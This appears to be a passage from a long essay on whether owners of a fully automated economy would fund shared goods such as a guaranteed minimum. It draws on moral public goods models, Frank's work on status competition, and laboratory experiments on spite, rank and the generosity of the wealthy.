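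Drago and Laine use a theory about ancient weapons to suggest how much this matters. Bronze was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and they report that power spread and inequality fell. The pattern is far from universal, since the Assyrian kings equipped huge armies with iron and ruled as despots. But even a despot had to feed his army. Cheap drones under one person's command would remove that need, and better surveillance could expose a revolt before it began. Drago and Laine therefore doubt that the threats that made Gulf rulers generous would work on rulers with advanced AI.

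Carvalho applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to full automation. He argues that elites who no longer feared strikes or riots would have no incentive to support a basic income, and that AI could weaken protest further by suppressing dissent and keeping people absorbed in virtual worlds. He presents this as an unlikely catastrophe worth preparing for.

*The benevolence of the butcher* proposes a way to restore something like a soldier's power to refuse orders. Each citizen would hold part of a cryptographic key that the machines needed before they could carry out an order, so thousands or millions of people acting together could block it. By the post's own account, nobody has worked out how to stop a single person from freezing the whole country. The scheme would also have to be in place from the beginning, because someone who already commands the AI could ignore other people's shares in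 the company that owns it.

Votes may have the same weakness. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that democracies tend to last because citizens build parties and trade unions they will fight to keep, and because they gain more control over the army. A trade union can do little for people whose labour nobody wants, and an elected parliament controls a robot army only if the machines obey it. Norway's experience is therefore most reassuring about the early part of the transition, when the government still needs Norwegians to pay taxes and serve as soldiers.

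## The view that self-interested owners could agree to fund shared aims

Alexander's argument works only if at least one owner is generous enough to pay for everybody else. Even if no owner is that generous, each might agree to give if all the others had to give too, because a contribution that does little by itself would then be added to thousands or billions of others.

Milton Friedman, an economist better known for wanting less government, defended taxation for poverty relief in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited from its relief no matter who paid. People might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but not without that assurance. Neighbours in a small community can put pressure on anyone who holds back, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal one. He therefore accepted that the state should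 set a floor under everyone's standard of living, as high as most people were willing to tax themselves for. He did not extend the argument to equal shares, because a tax that takes from some people for the sake of justice does not help them get something they want.

In *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969), Hochman and Rodgers built a formal model of redistribution on the same idea, that one person's satisfaction can depend on another's income.

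### A kingdom that would vote to tax itself

*Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) gave the idea its current name. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as the end of poverty, and value no matter who pays for it. Christiano imagines a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants combined. Each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount to their welfare.

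A coin is then worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant. By the noble's own values, giving a coin away does only a hundredth as much good as keeping it, so no noble gives anything. A tax of one coin on every noble, however, brings the peasants a thousand coins, which by each noble's values does ten times as much good as keeping one coin. The nobles would favour more tax until their combined income fell to the level of the peasants' combined income. With these numbers, they would give up 45 per cent of their income, each peasant would go from 1 unit to 5.5, and each noble would keep 5,500.

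Christiano notes that the nobles would even prefer a 90 per cent income tax, shared out equally, to no tax. That is about the highest rate they would accept. He thinks the argument supports redistributing roughly half of income, but not the 99 per cent that would make incomes nearly equal.

With enough growth, the nobles would give something even without an agreement. Suppose each noble's income rises 10,000-fold while each peasant's stays at 1 unit. Each noble then has 100 million times as much as a peasant, so giving is worthwhile even for a noble acting alone, and gifts continue until each peasant has about 100 units. This costs the nobles 0.1 per cent of their income. If they acted together, they would again give about half, and each peasant would have 50,000 units. So in a very rich world, moderately selfish owners might pay for a guaranteed minimum without any agreement, as Alexander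 expects, but would need one to give much more.

A small tax would not help in this second kingdom. Warr (1982) showed in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* that donors who care only about the result cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the state transfers. The nobles' tax would have to exceed 0.1 per cent of their income before the peasants gained anything.

### What the owners of galaxies would buy

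Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a note by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, applies the argument to resources far beyond anyone's needs. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, or with something that everyone values a little, such as civilisations of happy people. Each owner values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about other people's copies. If they act separately, they all make copies. If they all produce the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

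A more detailed version adds ordinary comforts. There are ten billion people and $100 trillion to spend, and everything costs one dollar per unit. Each person's satisfaction is

$$u = \sqrt{x} + 0.025\,y + (5\times10^{-12})\,g$$

where *x* is what they spend on their own comforts, *y* is what they spend on copies of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Comforts matter a great deal at first and then less and less. The other two goods never lose their appeal.

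For a single ruler who owns everything, an extra dollar of comforts adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches $400. After that, the ruler gains more by buying copies. A dollar spent on the shared good adds one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on copies, so the ruler never buys any of it.

If each person instead has an equal share of the money, $10,000, and decides alone, they all reason as the ruler did and spend $400 on comforts and $9,600 on copies.

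Finally, if the ten billion people bind themselves to contribute together, each dollar a person gives comes with a dollar from each of the others. Together these buy ten billion dollars' worth of the shared good and add 0.05 to each person's satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. Once a person has spent $100 on comforts, a dollar contributed also adds more than another dollar of comforts, so each person spends $100 on comforts and contributes the other $9,900.

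| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion owners, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion owners, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |
| One billion owners, together | $0.4 trillion | $99.6 trillion | $0 |

The last row shows the result for fewer owners, one billion people with $100,000 each. A dollar from each of them would add only 0.005 to each person's satisfaction, a fifth of the 0.025 each would get by spending it on copies, so they would choose copies even if they could coordinate perfectly. The shared good becomes worth buying only when the number of contributors times 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> exceeds 0.025, which takes more than five billion people. Spending on it jumps from nothing with 4.9 billion owners to about $98 trillion with 5.1 billion.

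Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely, provided that people can still coordinate. How widely depends on how strongly owners prefer their private projects to shared aims. Forethought considers it quite plausible that they prefer them by a factor of a few thousand or a few million, and somewhat plausible that the factor is a few billion. A hundred owners might therefore fund very little, while a hundred million might fund a great deal.

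Counting owners can mislead if some are much richer than others. Under a tax that takes the same percentage from everyone, an owner with a tenth of all wealth pays a tenth of the cost, so each dollar they pay brings only ten dollars of the shared good, even if there are billions of other taxpayers. If this owner values a dollar spent on private projects a thousand times as much as a dollar of the shared good, they will vote against the tax. So would anyone with the same preference and more than a thousandth of all wealth. Trammell and Patel predict a future where a few families end up with nearly everything, and those families, whose consent would matter most, would gain least from the tax.

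MacAskill gives another reason to fear a single ruler in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He argues that any one person probably has mistaken moral views, even after reflection, and that people who win total power tend to be worse than average, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao were. Someone with no equals also hears less disagreement. If many groups hold power, they can trade. A group that cares mostly about Earth's living things could look after nearby resources, while a group that wants to create as many happy lives as possible could take distant ones, and each might get nearly everything it wanted. He acknowledges that a few powerful actors could better protect humanity when many others are able to build catastrophic weapons.

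### Why each owner would rather let others pay

In the example of ten billion owners, everyone's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505 if they all contribute. But one owner who secretly kept buying copies while the rest contributed would reach 755, and the missing $9,900 would make no noticeable difference to the shared good. Every owner faces the same temptation, and if they all keep buying copies, everyone's satisfaction returns to 260.

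Social pressure can keep people honest in a village, as Friedman said. Forethought doubts that it would work in groups larger than hundreds or thousands of people, and points out that a norm can just as easily support an arbitrary cause.

Contracts look more promising, because an owner can promise to pay only if enough others do. But it is hard to decide how many is enough. One stubborn or confused person can block a contract that everyone must sign, while if only 90 per cent must sign, each person can hope to be among the 10 per cent who pay nothing. In Forethought's calculation, 1,000 people can each pledge a dollar to a shared good that they value 1 per cent as much as their private projects, and the contract needs 900 pledges. Success would be worth $9 to each of them. If they all sign with the same probability and nobody can do better by changing their own, that probability is about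 89.5 per cent and the contract succeeds only a third of the time.

Larger groups do better if the potential gains are enormous. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1 per cent as much as their own projects, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it 0.001 per cent as much, each signer would still get $900 of benefit for a dollar if the contract succeeded, but the chance of success falls to 0.001 per cent. Some economists have proposed a small reward for signing a contract that fails, but this doesn't stop people from hoping that others will pay.

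Better technology might make cheating easier. An owner who expected to be asked for money could alter their mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good, leaving no honest reason to include them in the deal. If all owners did this, none would be left to pay. The organisers could announce in advance that they would bill anyone who had ever cared about the good, but owners could try to alter themselves before the announcement.

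Taxes avoid most of this because the government doesn't have to persuade each person separately. Forethought considers them the best available method, so it wants future societies to keep governments that can tax, even across galaxies. However, people who don't value the shared good must also pay for it, and Christiano accepts that the most selfish people might lose a little.

The politics of his kingdom are harder if the peasants can vote. The nobles would approve a 45 per cent transfer if they were the only voters, but the million peasants would do better still under equal shares. Friedman worried in 1962 that a system in which most people tax themselves to help a minority could become one in which a majority taxes an unwilling minority for its own benefit. The only safeguard he could suggest was voters' self-restraint. Under full automation most people might own very little, so owners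 who wanted a moderate tax might still oppose any government strong enough to collect it.

If instead the owners control the machines that enforce the law, their tax is a voluntary agreement among themselves. A few dozen owners might manage that, since each could watch the others and stop paying if somebody cheated. Forethought has looked less closely at arrangements with repeated rounds, such as Trammell and Ho's "philanthropic equilibrium". The small number of owners also limits what they gain, because each dollar an owner contributes brings in only a few dozen more from the others. Thirty equal owners would gain from the agreement only if each valued the shared good more than a thirtieth as much as their own projects. In a group of millions, each member could care far less about the shared good and still gain.

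### Other tastes and worse aims

These results depend heavily on how people's spending responds to prices and wealth. Forethought points out that people today seem to spend a fixed share of their income on good causes. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give a larger share. Such a person who gave away 2 per cent would still give 2 per cent if an agreement made the shared good ten billion times cheaper, or if wealth were spread more widely. That would devote little of the galaxies' resources to shared aims, though it would be plenty for a guaranteed minimum after 100-fold growth.

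Concentrated wealth can also be better for the shared good. A king who had the combined income of Christiano's thousand nobles, and who cared as much about himself as about all the peasants, would give away 45 per cent without needing anyone's agreement. The nobles would give the same share if they voted together, but nothing if they acted separately. Extra money matters less to a person as they get richer, so the king has less use for the last part of that income than a thousand nobles sharing it would. Unlike the ruler in Forethought's main example, he has no project that stays equally attractive at any scale.

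In some cases a single ruler gives more to a shared good than a coordinated group of owners would. Suppose each person values one unit for themselves at 1 and wants nothing beyond it, and each unit spent on the shared good is worth 0.05 to everybody. A ruler with 100 units keeps one and gives 99. Ten owners with 10 units each also keep one each, because if all ten gave up that unit, each would get only 0.5 in return. Together they give 90. The difference matters little if resources are vast compared with what people want for themselves, but with 12 units in total, the ruler would give 11 and the ten owners only 2.

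Forethought still expects wants that can never be satisfied to matter most in the long run. People who have them would spend nearly everything on them after meeting their other needs. They would also trade safe resources near Earth for risky claims to distant galaxies, while more easily satisfied people would prefer the safe resources. If that is right, most of the universe will belong to people whose generosity depends on having many partners.

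The shared aim may also be a bad one. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and lists sadism among the aims people might come to share. A milder possibility, more relevant here, is that each owner might take a slight pleasure in living above a population of dependants. Keeping that population dependent would then be a shared good for the owners, and they would have the same reason to pay for it together. The argument shows that the agreement makes the owners better off by their own standards, but it doesn't cover the effects on anyone outside the agreement.

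Owners might also prefer to share with their own group. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit spent on private projects at 1, on the nation at 0.01, and on everyone at 0.0001. If a billion nationalists each agree to give a unit to the nation, the agreement is worth 10 million to the nationalist. A similar agreement among all ten billion people to benefit everyone is worth only 1 million, so the nationalist would choose to fund the nation. This resembles the Gulf monarchies, which treat citizens lavishly and foreign workers much less well.

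When people can pay each other to behave well, they can also use threats to extort money. For example, if vegetarians started paying farmers to close factory farms, someone could threaten to open an exceptionally cruel farm unless the vegetarians paid. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this kind of blackmail is his biggest worry about a world of widely distributed power and trade.

Forethought also describes cooperation between people who can never communicate, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many beings who reason much as you do, so your decision to fund a shared good is evidence that they will too. Someone who cares about that evidence cannot expect to free-ride, because their free-riding would suggest that the others were doing the same. Even a lone dictator would have such partners. But the argument depends on a disputed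 theory of rational choice, and the note's authors disagree with one another about how large the effect would be.

### When the private good is status

A copy of oneself is just as enjoyable however many copies the neighbours have, but status is worth less when rivals have more of it. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) that this gives rivals a strong reason to restrain each other. Most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000. But most would also take four weeks' holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. Comparison matters more for houses than for holidays, so people work too much and buy houses that are too big, much as rival countries buy weapons that leave neither of them safer. If comparison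 mattered equally for everything, there would be no such race, and rivals would gain nothing by restraining each other.

Frank's remedy is a steeply progressive tax on spending. A family would report its income, subtract its savings and a generous allowance, and pay a rising rate on the rest. Frank (2025), in *Paying for Expanded Care Provision*, thinks wealthy people oppose such taxes because they imagine the effect by remembering losses such as a divorce or a house fire, which made them poorer while their rivals stayed rich. The tax would make their rivals poorer too, so the highest bidders would stay the same and "the same penthouses end up in the same hands as before". Foreign billionaires who escaped the tax could outbid the locals, so he would charge them a levy on purchases.

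We can put this into the earlier model by replacing the copies with status. Let an owner's satisfaction be

$$u = \ln(y/\bar{y}) + k\,g$$

where *y* is what the owner spends on towers and other displays, *ȳ* is what the average rival spends, *g* is total spending on the shared good, and *k* is how much the owner cares about it. If everyone cuts their displays by 99 per cent, *y*/*ȳ* stays the same and the savings go to the shared good. All of them gain as long as *k* is above zero, even if there are only two of them. Forethought's example needed five billion contributors because each gave up copies they valued. Rivals for status, taken together, give up nothing. The temptation to cheat remains, since an owner who kept building while the others stopped would tower over them very cheaply, so they would still need a tax or some way of watching each other.

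This result would surprise anyone who fears vain owners more than greedy ones. It assumes that the displays have no other use. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, object that luxuries often become necessities, so taxing them also harms everyone who would later have bought them. Mobile phones are an example. The objection would be weaker if AI could develop cheap products without rich customers paying for the early versions.

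Frank's tax also exempts savings, which encourages people to save. It would restrain an owner who builds palaces, but not one who takes pride in the size of his fortune. Trammell and Patel expect people who save nearly everything to end up richest. Restraining competition over the size of fortunes would require a tax on wealth.

### When the person at the top would refuse

Frank says that higher taxes on all the wealthy leave their relative purchasing power unaffected. Strictly, this is true only if everyone pays the same percentage. Suppose two owners spend 1,000 and 500 units, and a progressive tax leaves them 200 and 175. The first can still outbid the second for any single penthouse, so an owner who cares only about rank has lost nothing. But the ratio between them has fallen from 2 to about 1.14. An owner who cares about that ratio would refuse the tax, and so might one who cares only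 about rank but fears being overtaken. Both could accept a flat-rate tax.

What the tax pays for also matters. If it makes poor people richer, an owner who measures themselves against the poor loses some of their lead. The economist David Friedman argued to Frank that if people cared about relative position, the rich would want to grind down the poor. In *Robert Frank's Reply*, which Friedman posted, Frank answered that the comfortable don't compete with the poor for jobs, partners or houses, so ending poverty wouldn't change their standing. This resembles Veblen's point that people rarely compare themselves with those below them.

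That is a good answer as long as the owner has peers. A single owner of everything has no rivals, so there is no wasteful race whose end would free up resources to share. If this person cares about status, the only people left to compare with are those below. Someone close to winning the race outright might also refuse a truce, since it would preserve rivals whom they could otherwise leave far behind.

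The top-ranked owner might also object to a tax because they want to give the money away themselves. Donors can get public credit that taxpayers don't, as Carnegie did for the libraries that bear his name. An owner whose status came from being the greatest benefactor would lose that status if everyone had to contribute at the same rate, even if the poor received more.

Frank's reply also gives a reason that status-seekers could have to pay for their rank. High rank requires people of low rank, and in most workplaces those people can leave. He thinks this is why the most productive workers in a firm usually earn less than they produce and the least productive earn more. The top workers are in effect paying the others to stay. People can rarely leave a whole society, so those at the top get their rank free, and Frank sees redistributive taxes as a fair price for it. Owners of an automated economy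 who wanted others beneath them would have to pay that price if the others had somewhere else to live and the means to get there. If one person owned everywhere, that owner would not have to pay, because the others would have nowhere else to go.

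## Evidence on how much people care about relative position

How an owner would respond to Frank's tax, or to a machine that made everyone else richer, depends on how much the owner cares about being ahead. Economists have tried to measure this in ordinary people by asking them to choose between imaginary societies and by letting them destroy each other's money. Many people seem to care about status. But when they harm others in these experiments, it is often because they feel cheated or afraid, not because they want to keep others down.

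### Choosing between two societies

For a 1998 paper, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. One question described two societies with the same prices. In the first, you earn $50,000 a year and everybody else earns $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and everybody else earns $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 per cent preferred the first.

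People answered differently about other goods. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such findings, reports that they cared most about being ahead in looks and intelligence and least about being ahead in holiday time. In a follow-up survey in 2005, health and safety were among the things for which relative position mattered least. This is encouraging for a guaranteed minimum, which would consist largely of such things, because people who mind their neighbours having a bigger house may not mind them getting a cure for cancer.

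The answers about income are harder to interpret. Choosing the first society means halving your own income to make everyone else's eight times smaller. In the earlier model, a person who compares ratios would do this only if *a*, their dislike of others catching up, exceeded *w*, their concern for others, by more than a third. Such a person would also refuse to let strangers get richer, even if it cost them nothing. It is hard to believe that half the staff and students of a school of public health would refuse that.

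Rank comparison is a more plausible explanation, because respondents were also choosing between coming first and coming last. Some may also have expected richer neighbours to outbid them for houses, despite what the question said about prices. The University of Vermont, where Solnick teaches, summed up a later survey of hers by saying that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses".

In *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption?* (2005), Francisco Alpizar and two colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the satisfaction people in Costa Rica expected from a higher income came from having more relative to others. They also found that people cared more about their relative position for cars and houses than for holidays and insurance. Results from poor countries are mixed. Alpaslan Akay and colleagues surveyed farmers in rural Ethiopia and found that they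 cared little about relative income, perhaps because a neighbour who does well can help in a bad year.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the conclusion that people would give up real income for relative income. It presents new survey results and argues that people's actual choices show they want to be richer in absolute terms. Migration seems a good example, since millions of people have moved from places where they ranked in the middle to richer countries where they started near the bottom. But many migrants still compare themselves with people back home, so their choice doesn't prove that they are indifferent to rank.

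### Income rank and satisfaction with life

Real incomes provide a better test of whether people compare ranks or ratios. *Money and Happiness* (Boyce, Brown and Moore, 2010) used 86,679 answers from about 12,000 British adults, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 in surveys between 1997 and 2004. The researchers ranked each person by the share of others in the sample who had lower incomes. Those at the top were 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than those at the bottom, after allowing for things like age, marriage and disability. Income itself did not help predict satisfaction once rank was taken into account.

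They also compared people with others in the same region, of the same age, or of the same sex and education. In each case, rank within the group predicted satisfaction better than a person's income and the group's average income combined. This is some of the best evidence that people compare ranks, because someone who compared ratios would care how far their income was above or below the average.

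But the effect is small. The model with rank explained 8.38 per cent of the differences in satisfaction, compared with 8.26 per cent for the model with income. When the researchers followed the same people over time, the gap in satisfaction between the bottom and the top shrank to about 0.06 standard deviations. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect lasting differences between people, for example if cheerful people earn more. The same researchers report in *Additional analyses* that their conclusion holds under several other statistical assumptions.

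They found that people above a person count 1.75 times as much as people below. If *L* people are poorer than someone and *H* are richer, the person's felt rank is

$$R = \frac{L}{L + 1.75H}$$

A person in the middle has a felt rank of 0.36 instead of 0.5. For the richest person, *H* is zero, so *R* is 1 whether the others are starving or nearly as rich. Being overtaken would hurt much more in a small group than in a large one. Falling from first to second would lower a person's felt rank from 1 to 0.36 among three owners, but would hardly change it among a million people. If owners compare themselves only with each other, they might therefore fight hard over rank and still have no reason to keep everyone else poor.

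### Paying to burn other people's money

None of this shows whether people would harm others to get ahead. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested this at Warwick University with 116 people, mostly students, in anonymous groups of four. Everyone placed bets for ten rounds. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet got more money to bet with and then a gift, and the others knew it. They ended up with about £11 each, and the other two with about £6.

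Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price between 2 and 25 pence per pound destroyed. Nobody could make money this way, but 62.5 per cent of the players did it, and on average players lost almost half their earnings. Raising the price did not change how many people destroyed money, although they destroyed less at 25 pence.

That pattern doesn't fit ratio comparison well. In the earlier model, a player with £6 would start burning at a price of 2 pence if *a* exceeded *w* by about 0.09, but at 25 pence the gap would have to be about 1.2. Many players should therefore have stopped burning as the price rose.

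A sense of unfairness explains more. Players usually burned the most from whoever was richest. Those without a gift destroyed almost a pound for every pound others had been given, but less of the money others had won by betting. The lucky players, who had received gifts, mainly destroyed winnings. One of them expected an attack and wrote afterwards, "So I fried them first". Among the lucky players who burned money, about 15 per cent burned at least as much from the poorer players as from the other lucky one.

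In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) found the same split over who deserved what. Players who received no arbitrary gifts went after the gifts of those who did, while the recipients were at least as aggressive towards money others had earned. People seem to adopt whichever idea of fairness suits their position, and owners of machines might too.

*Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) describes another game in which people paid to raise some incomes and cut others, and inequality strongly influenced their choices. Someone who simply enjoyed causing harm would not pay to make others richer. Most of this hostility is aimed at people who have more, so it gives owners more reason to fear the poor than the reverse.

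### Destruction without a grievance

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove every reason for resentment. Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. They worked in anonymous pairs, and both partners had the same expected earnings. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's pay, at no cost and for no reward. In one version, the partner could see exactly what the student had done. In the other, the partner also suffered a random loss of up to €1.60, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student had destroyed anything.

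Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5 per cent of decisions when the partner could see what they had done, and in 39.4 per cent when they could hide it. Those who had earned less were no more destructive, so envy doesn't explain the result. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute it to pleasure in being nasty, although they accept that students may have wanted to get ahead of their partners or may have expected their partners to destroy their money.

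Later experiments support the second possibility. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews games in which a player can pay to wipe out the other's savings and prevent any revenge. In one game, 77.8 per cent attacked when both players had this power, and nobody did when only one had it. In another, about half attacked when both had it, and 4 per cent when only one did. Fear of being attacked can therefore make people destructive even if hardly any of them want to do harm.

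But in two other experiments, 11 and 15.5 per cent of people destroyed money even when the victim could not strike back. The lower figure comes from a 2026 experiment by Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago with more than 400 Americans, who could reduce a stranger's income for free. Telling them the stranger's politics made supporters of both parties more destructive. Telling them about unequal incomes had that effect mainly on Republicans.

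The 11 per cent figure is evidence about status as well as spite. Anyone who cared more about their lead over this stranger than about the stranger's welfare should have destroyed the money, since doing so cost nothing. Only about one in ten people did, far fewer than the 48 per cent who chose the poorer society in the Harvard survey. Some of the others may have held back because they thought it wrong, and outranking a stranger you will never meet brings little prestige. But the experiment suggests that few people will hurt someone just to be ahead of them. Even 11 per cent may be too high an estimate of spite, because another experiment in Jeon and Mago's review found much less destruction when people had something else to do.

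### Secrecy, cost and deserved wealth

These results vary widely with the games' rules. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People destroyed money in about 29 per cent of the decisions where they could, but the rate ranged from 14 per cent in games about cooperation to 60 per cent in games built around feuds. The table shows how much various conditions changed this rate, in percentage points. The right-hand column covers only the simplest destruction games, like those at Warwick and Tilburg.

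| Condition | All studies | Simplest games |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants, but not the victim, can see | 15 lower (uncertain) | 20 lower |
| People get their money by a fair process | 9 lower | 9 lower |
| The experimenter gives people money instead of letting them earn it | 11 higher | no clear effect |
| The person deciding has an unearned advantage | 14 lower | no clear effect |
| Destroying money costs something | no clear effect | 6 lower |

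Fairness has the most consistent effect. Recent work suggests that ideas about effort matter too. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Niszczota and Grützner in which people paid to reduce the earnings of others who had used AI to complete their tasks. Envy of their wealth did not explain this. People might feel similar resentment toward owners whose machines make them rich without any effort of their own.

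Secrecy has a less straightforward effect. In a Namibian experiment with 480 people, 15.8 per cent destroyed money when they had to tell the researcher their choice in person, 29.8 per cent when the researcher could identify them but other participants couldn't, and 19.4 per cent when nobody could. Sharing responsibility may encourage destruction more than secrecy does. According to Jeon and Mago, *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer et al.) found that destruction rose from about 4 to 13 per cent when people decided as part of a group, but fell when they had to justify themselves to the others. A board of owners that never had to explain itself might therefore do harm that few of its members would do alone.

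We know much less about large stakes. Masclet and Rebière compared real payments with hypothetical ones and found that real money slightly reduced the amount people destroyed, but the sums were still small. Taking 80 cents from a student is very different from leaving someone without a home. People might be far more reluctant to cause serious harm, or they might be more tempted when the advantage is bigger.

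Abundance could itself make people less hostile. Jeon and Mago also discuss livestock herders in southern Namibia. In areas with poor grazing, 40 per cent of the herders destroyed another person's money, compared with 23 per cent in areas with better grazing. The two groups had similar cultures and politics. If scarcity caused the difference, people who grow up with plenty may be less spiteful, though they would still compete for whatever remained scarce.

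### The fear of being last

People may dislike being at the bottom without wanting to be at the top. In *Last-Place Aversion* (2014), Ilyana Kuziemko and three colleagues gave six players different amounts, from $1 to $6. Each player then had to give an extra $2 to the person just above or just below them. Players in second-to-last place, who had $2, were the most likely to choose the richer person. Giving the money to the poorest player would have raised that player to $3 and put the giver in last place.

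In a second game, players chose between a small certain gain and a gamble. Those in last place accepted gambles that could move them up, while players elsewhere in the ranking turned down similar ones. The researchers also found that Americans earning just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it. These workers may not have wanted the lowest-paid to catch up, though they could also have feared for their jobs.

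The laboratory evidence is weak. In 2016 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 18 economics experiments, and the last-place study was one of seven whose results did not replicate. The results of the $2 game could also be explained by a dislike of upsetting an existing order, because anyone who helped the person below would be overtaken, wherever they stood. A 2017 study by Wenwen Xie and colleagues found signs of this dislike even in people outside the order. When dividing money between two strangers, they were less willing to help the poorer one if the two would then swap places.

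Even if last-place aversion is real, it gives a rich owner no reason to keep others low. Someone who fears being last is content once anyone is below them, and an owner of galaxies could make everyone else a millionaire without coming near the bottom. A desire to keep others low is different, because an owner who has it may object to others' gains however far ahead they are. The fear of being last matters more for politics, because people slightly above the poorest might vote against a guaranteed minimum that would bring the poorest up to their level.

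### People who are already far ahead

The lucky players at Warwick had less than twice as much money as the others, and had it for less than an hour. An owner of nearly everything would have billions of times as much as other people and might have been rich all their life. Hardly any of these experiments have included even moderately wealthy people.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from a study by Jauernig and two colleagues, in which people competed and could then destroy each other's money. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than losers destroyed of each other's. A follow-up traced this behaviour to both spite and fear of attack. Karakostas and colleagues, however, found that people with an unearned advantage destroyed money less often than people who were equal, though the difference was not clear in the simplest games. It is therefore uncertain whether being ahead makes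 people harsher or more relaxed.

Of these findings, the preference for rank is the most likely to apply to owners, and it is mostly harmless to people far below them. Owners are unlikely to feel anger at undeserved wealth themselves, but they might fear it in others. That fear could be dangerous, since people in the experiments attacked most when they thought they were about to be attacked. Owners whose machines reliably obeyed them would have less to fear from the poor, but might have much to fear from other owners.

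The small minority who harm strangers for no reason are harder to dismiss, because one of them might end up owning everything and the experiments don't show whether such people are more likely to reach the top. There is better evidence on how wealthy people give away their own money than on whether they would stop others from catching up.

A better experiment would let several hundred very rich people choose, as in the earlier example, whether poorer people's holdings rise from 1 token to 10 while their own stay at 1,000. A second version would also multiply the rich person's tokens by ten. People who compare ratios would allow that change, while spiteful people would still block it. In a third version, one of the others would end up with 1,001 tokens, and a rich person who blocked only that change would care about rank.

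The poorer players would need to be unable to retaliate, so that fear didn't affect the result. The change should also sometimes fail at random, as at Tilburg, so that a rich participant could block it without anyone knowing. Tokens worth a few dollars might mean nothing to a millionaire, so the researchers could run the game for months and publish a ranking. They could also put people of ordinary means in the same position, to see whether the rich behave differently from anyone else given a thousand times as much as the other players.

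## Evidence on how the wealthy behave when free to share

Rich people already decide every year how much of their money to keep, and researchers have studied some of these decisions. In small experiments, the rich are usually at least as generous as other people. But most of them give away only a small part of their fortunes, and they rarely give up control along with the money.

### Millionaires with 100 euros

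Economists often measure generosity with a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to split money with another. Across more than a hundred such experiments, many of them with students, people give away about 28 per cent on average. For *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy recruited more than 600 Dutch bank customers with at least €1 million each and gave them €100 to split. The millionaires gave away about €71 on average when the other person had a low income, one of the highest figures on record, and less when the other person was also a millionaire.

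In another version, the poorer person could reject the offer, which left both players with nothing. The rich offered less in this version, although the threat of rejection should have made them offer more if they shared only because they feared what others could do to them. Perhaps the power to refuse made them see the other person as someone to bargain with rather than someone to help. The result is a small piece of evidence against Drago and Laine's view that people must be useful or threatening to be looked after.

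For these participants, €100 was at most 0.01 per cent of their wealth. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether the rich are generous when giving costs them almost nothing, which Alexander's argument depends on, but it doesn't test whether they would give up a tenth of what they own. The money also came from the researchers, not the participants' savings, and customers who agree to help with research may be kinder than those who ignore the invitation.

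### Equality or a larger total

Many students at top law schools will soon be rich, and some will help write the rules for everyone else. Boston University pointed out in 2015 that all nine Supreme Court justices had attended law school at Yale or Harvard. That year Raymond Fisman and three colleagues published *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, a study of 208 Yale law students. According to Harvard Law School's *Economic Inequality*, the researchers tested students in 2007, 2010 and 2013 and compared them with other groups of Americans.

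Each student played a dictator game many times, and the price of giving changed from round to round. Sometimes the other person gained more than the student gave up, and sometimes less. This let the researchers separate selfishness from a second preference, for equal shares or for a larger total. They described both with the formula

$$U = \left[\alpha s^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

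where *s* is what the student keeps and *o* is what the other person receives. A high *α* means that the student mostly cares about their own money. If *ρ* is close to 1, the student cares about the total and not about how equal the shares are. If *ρ* is far below zero, the student wants the shares to be nearly equal.

For example, the table shows how much of their money two slightly selfish people (*α* = 0.6) would each spend on the other.

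| Preference | Each dollar given delivers $1 | Each dollar given delivers $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger total (*ρ* = 0.5) | 31% | 47% |
| Equal shares (*ρ* = −1) | 45% | 37% |

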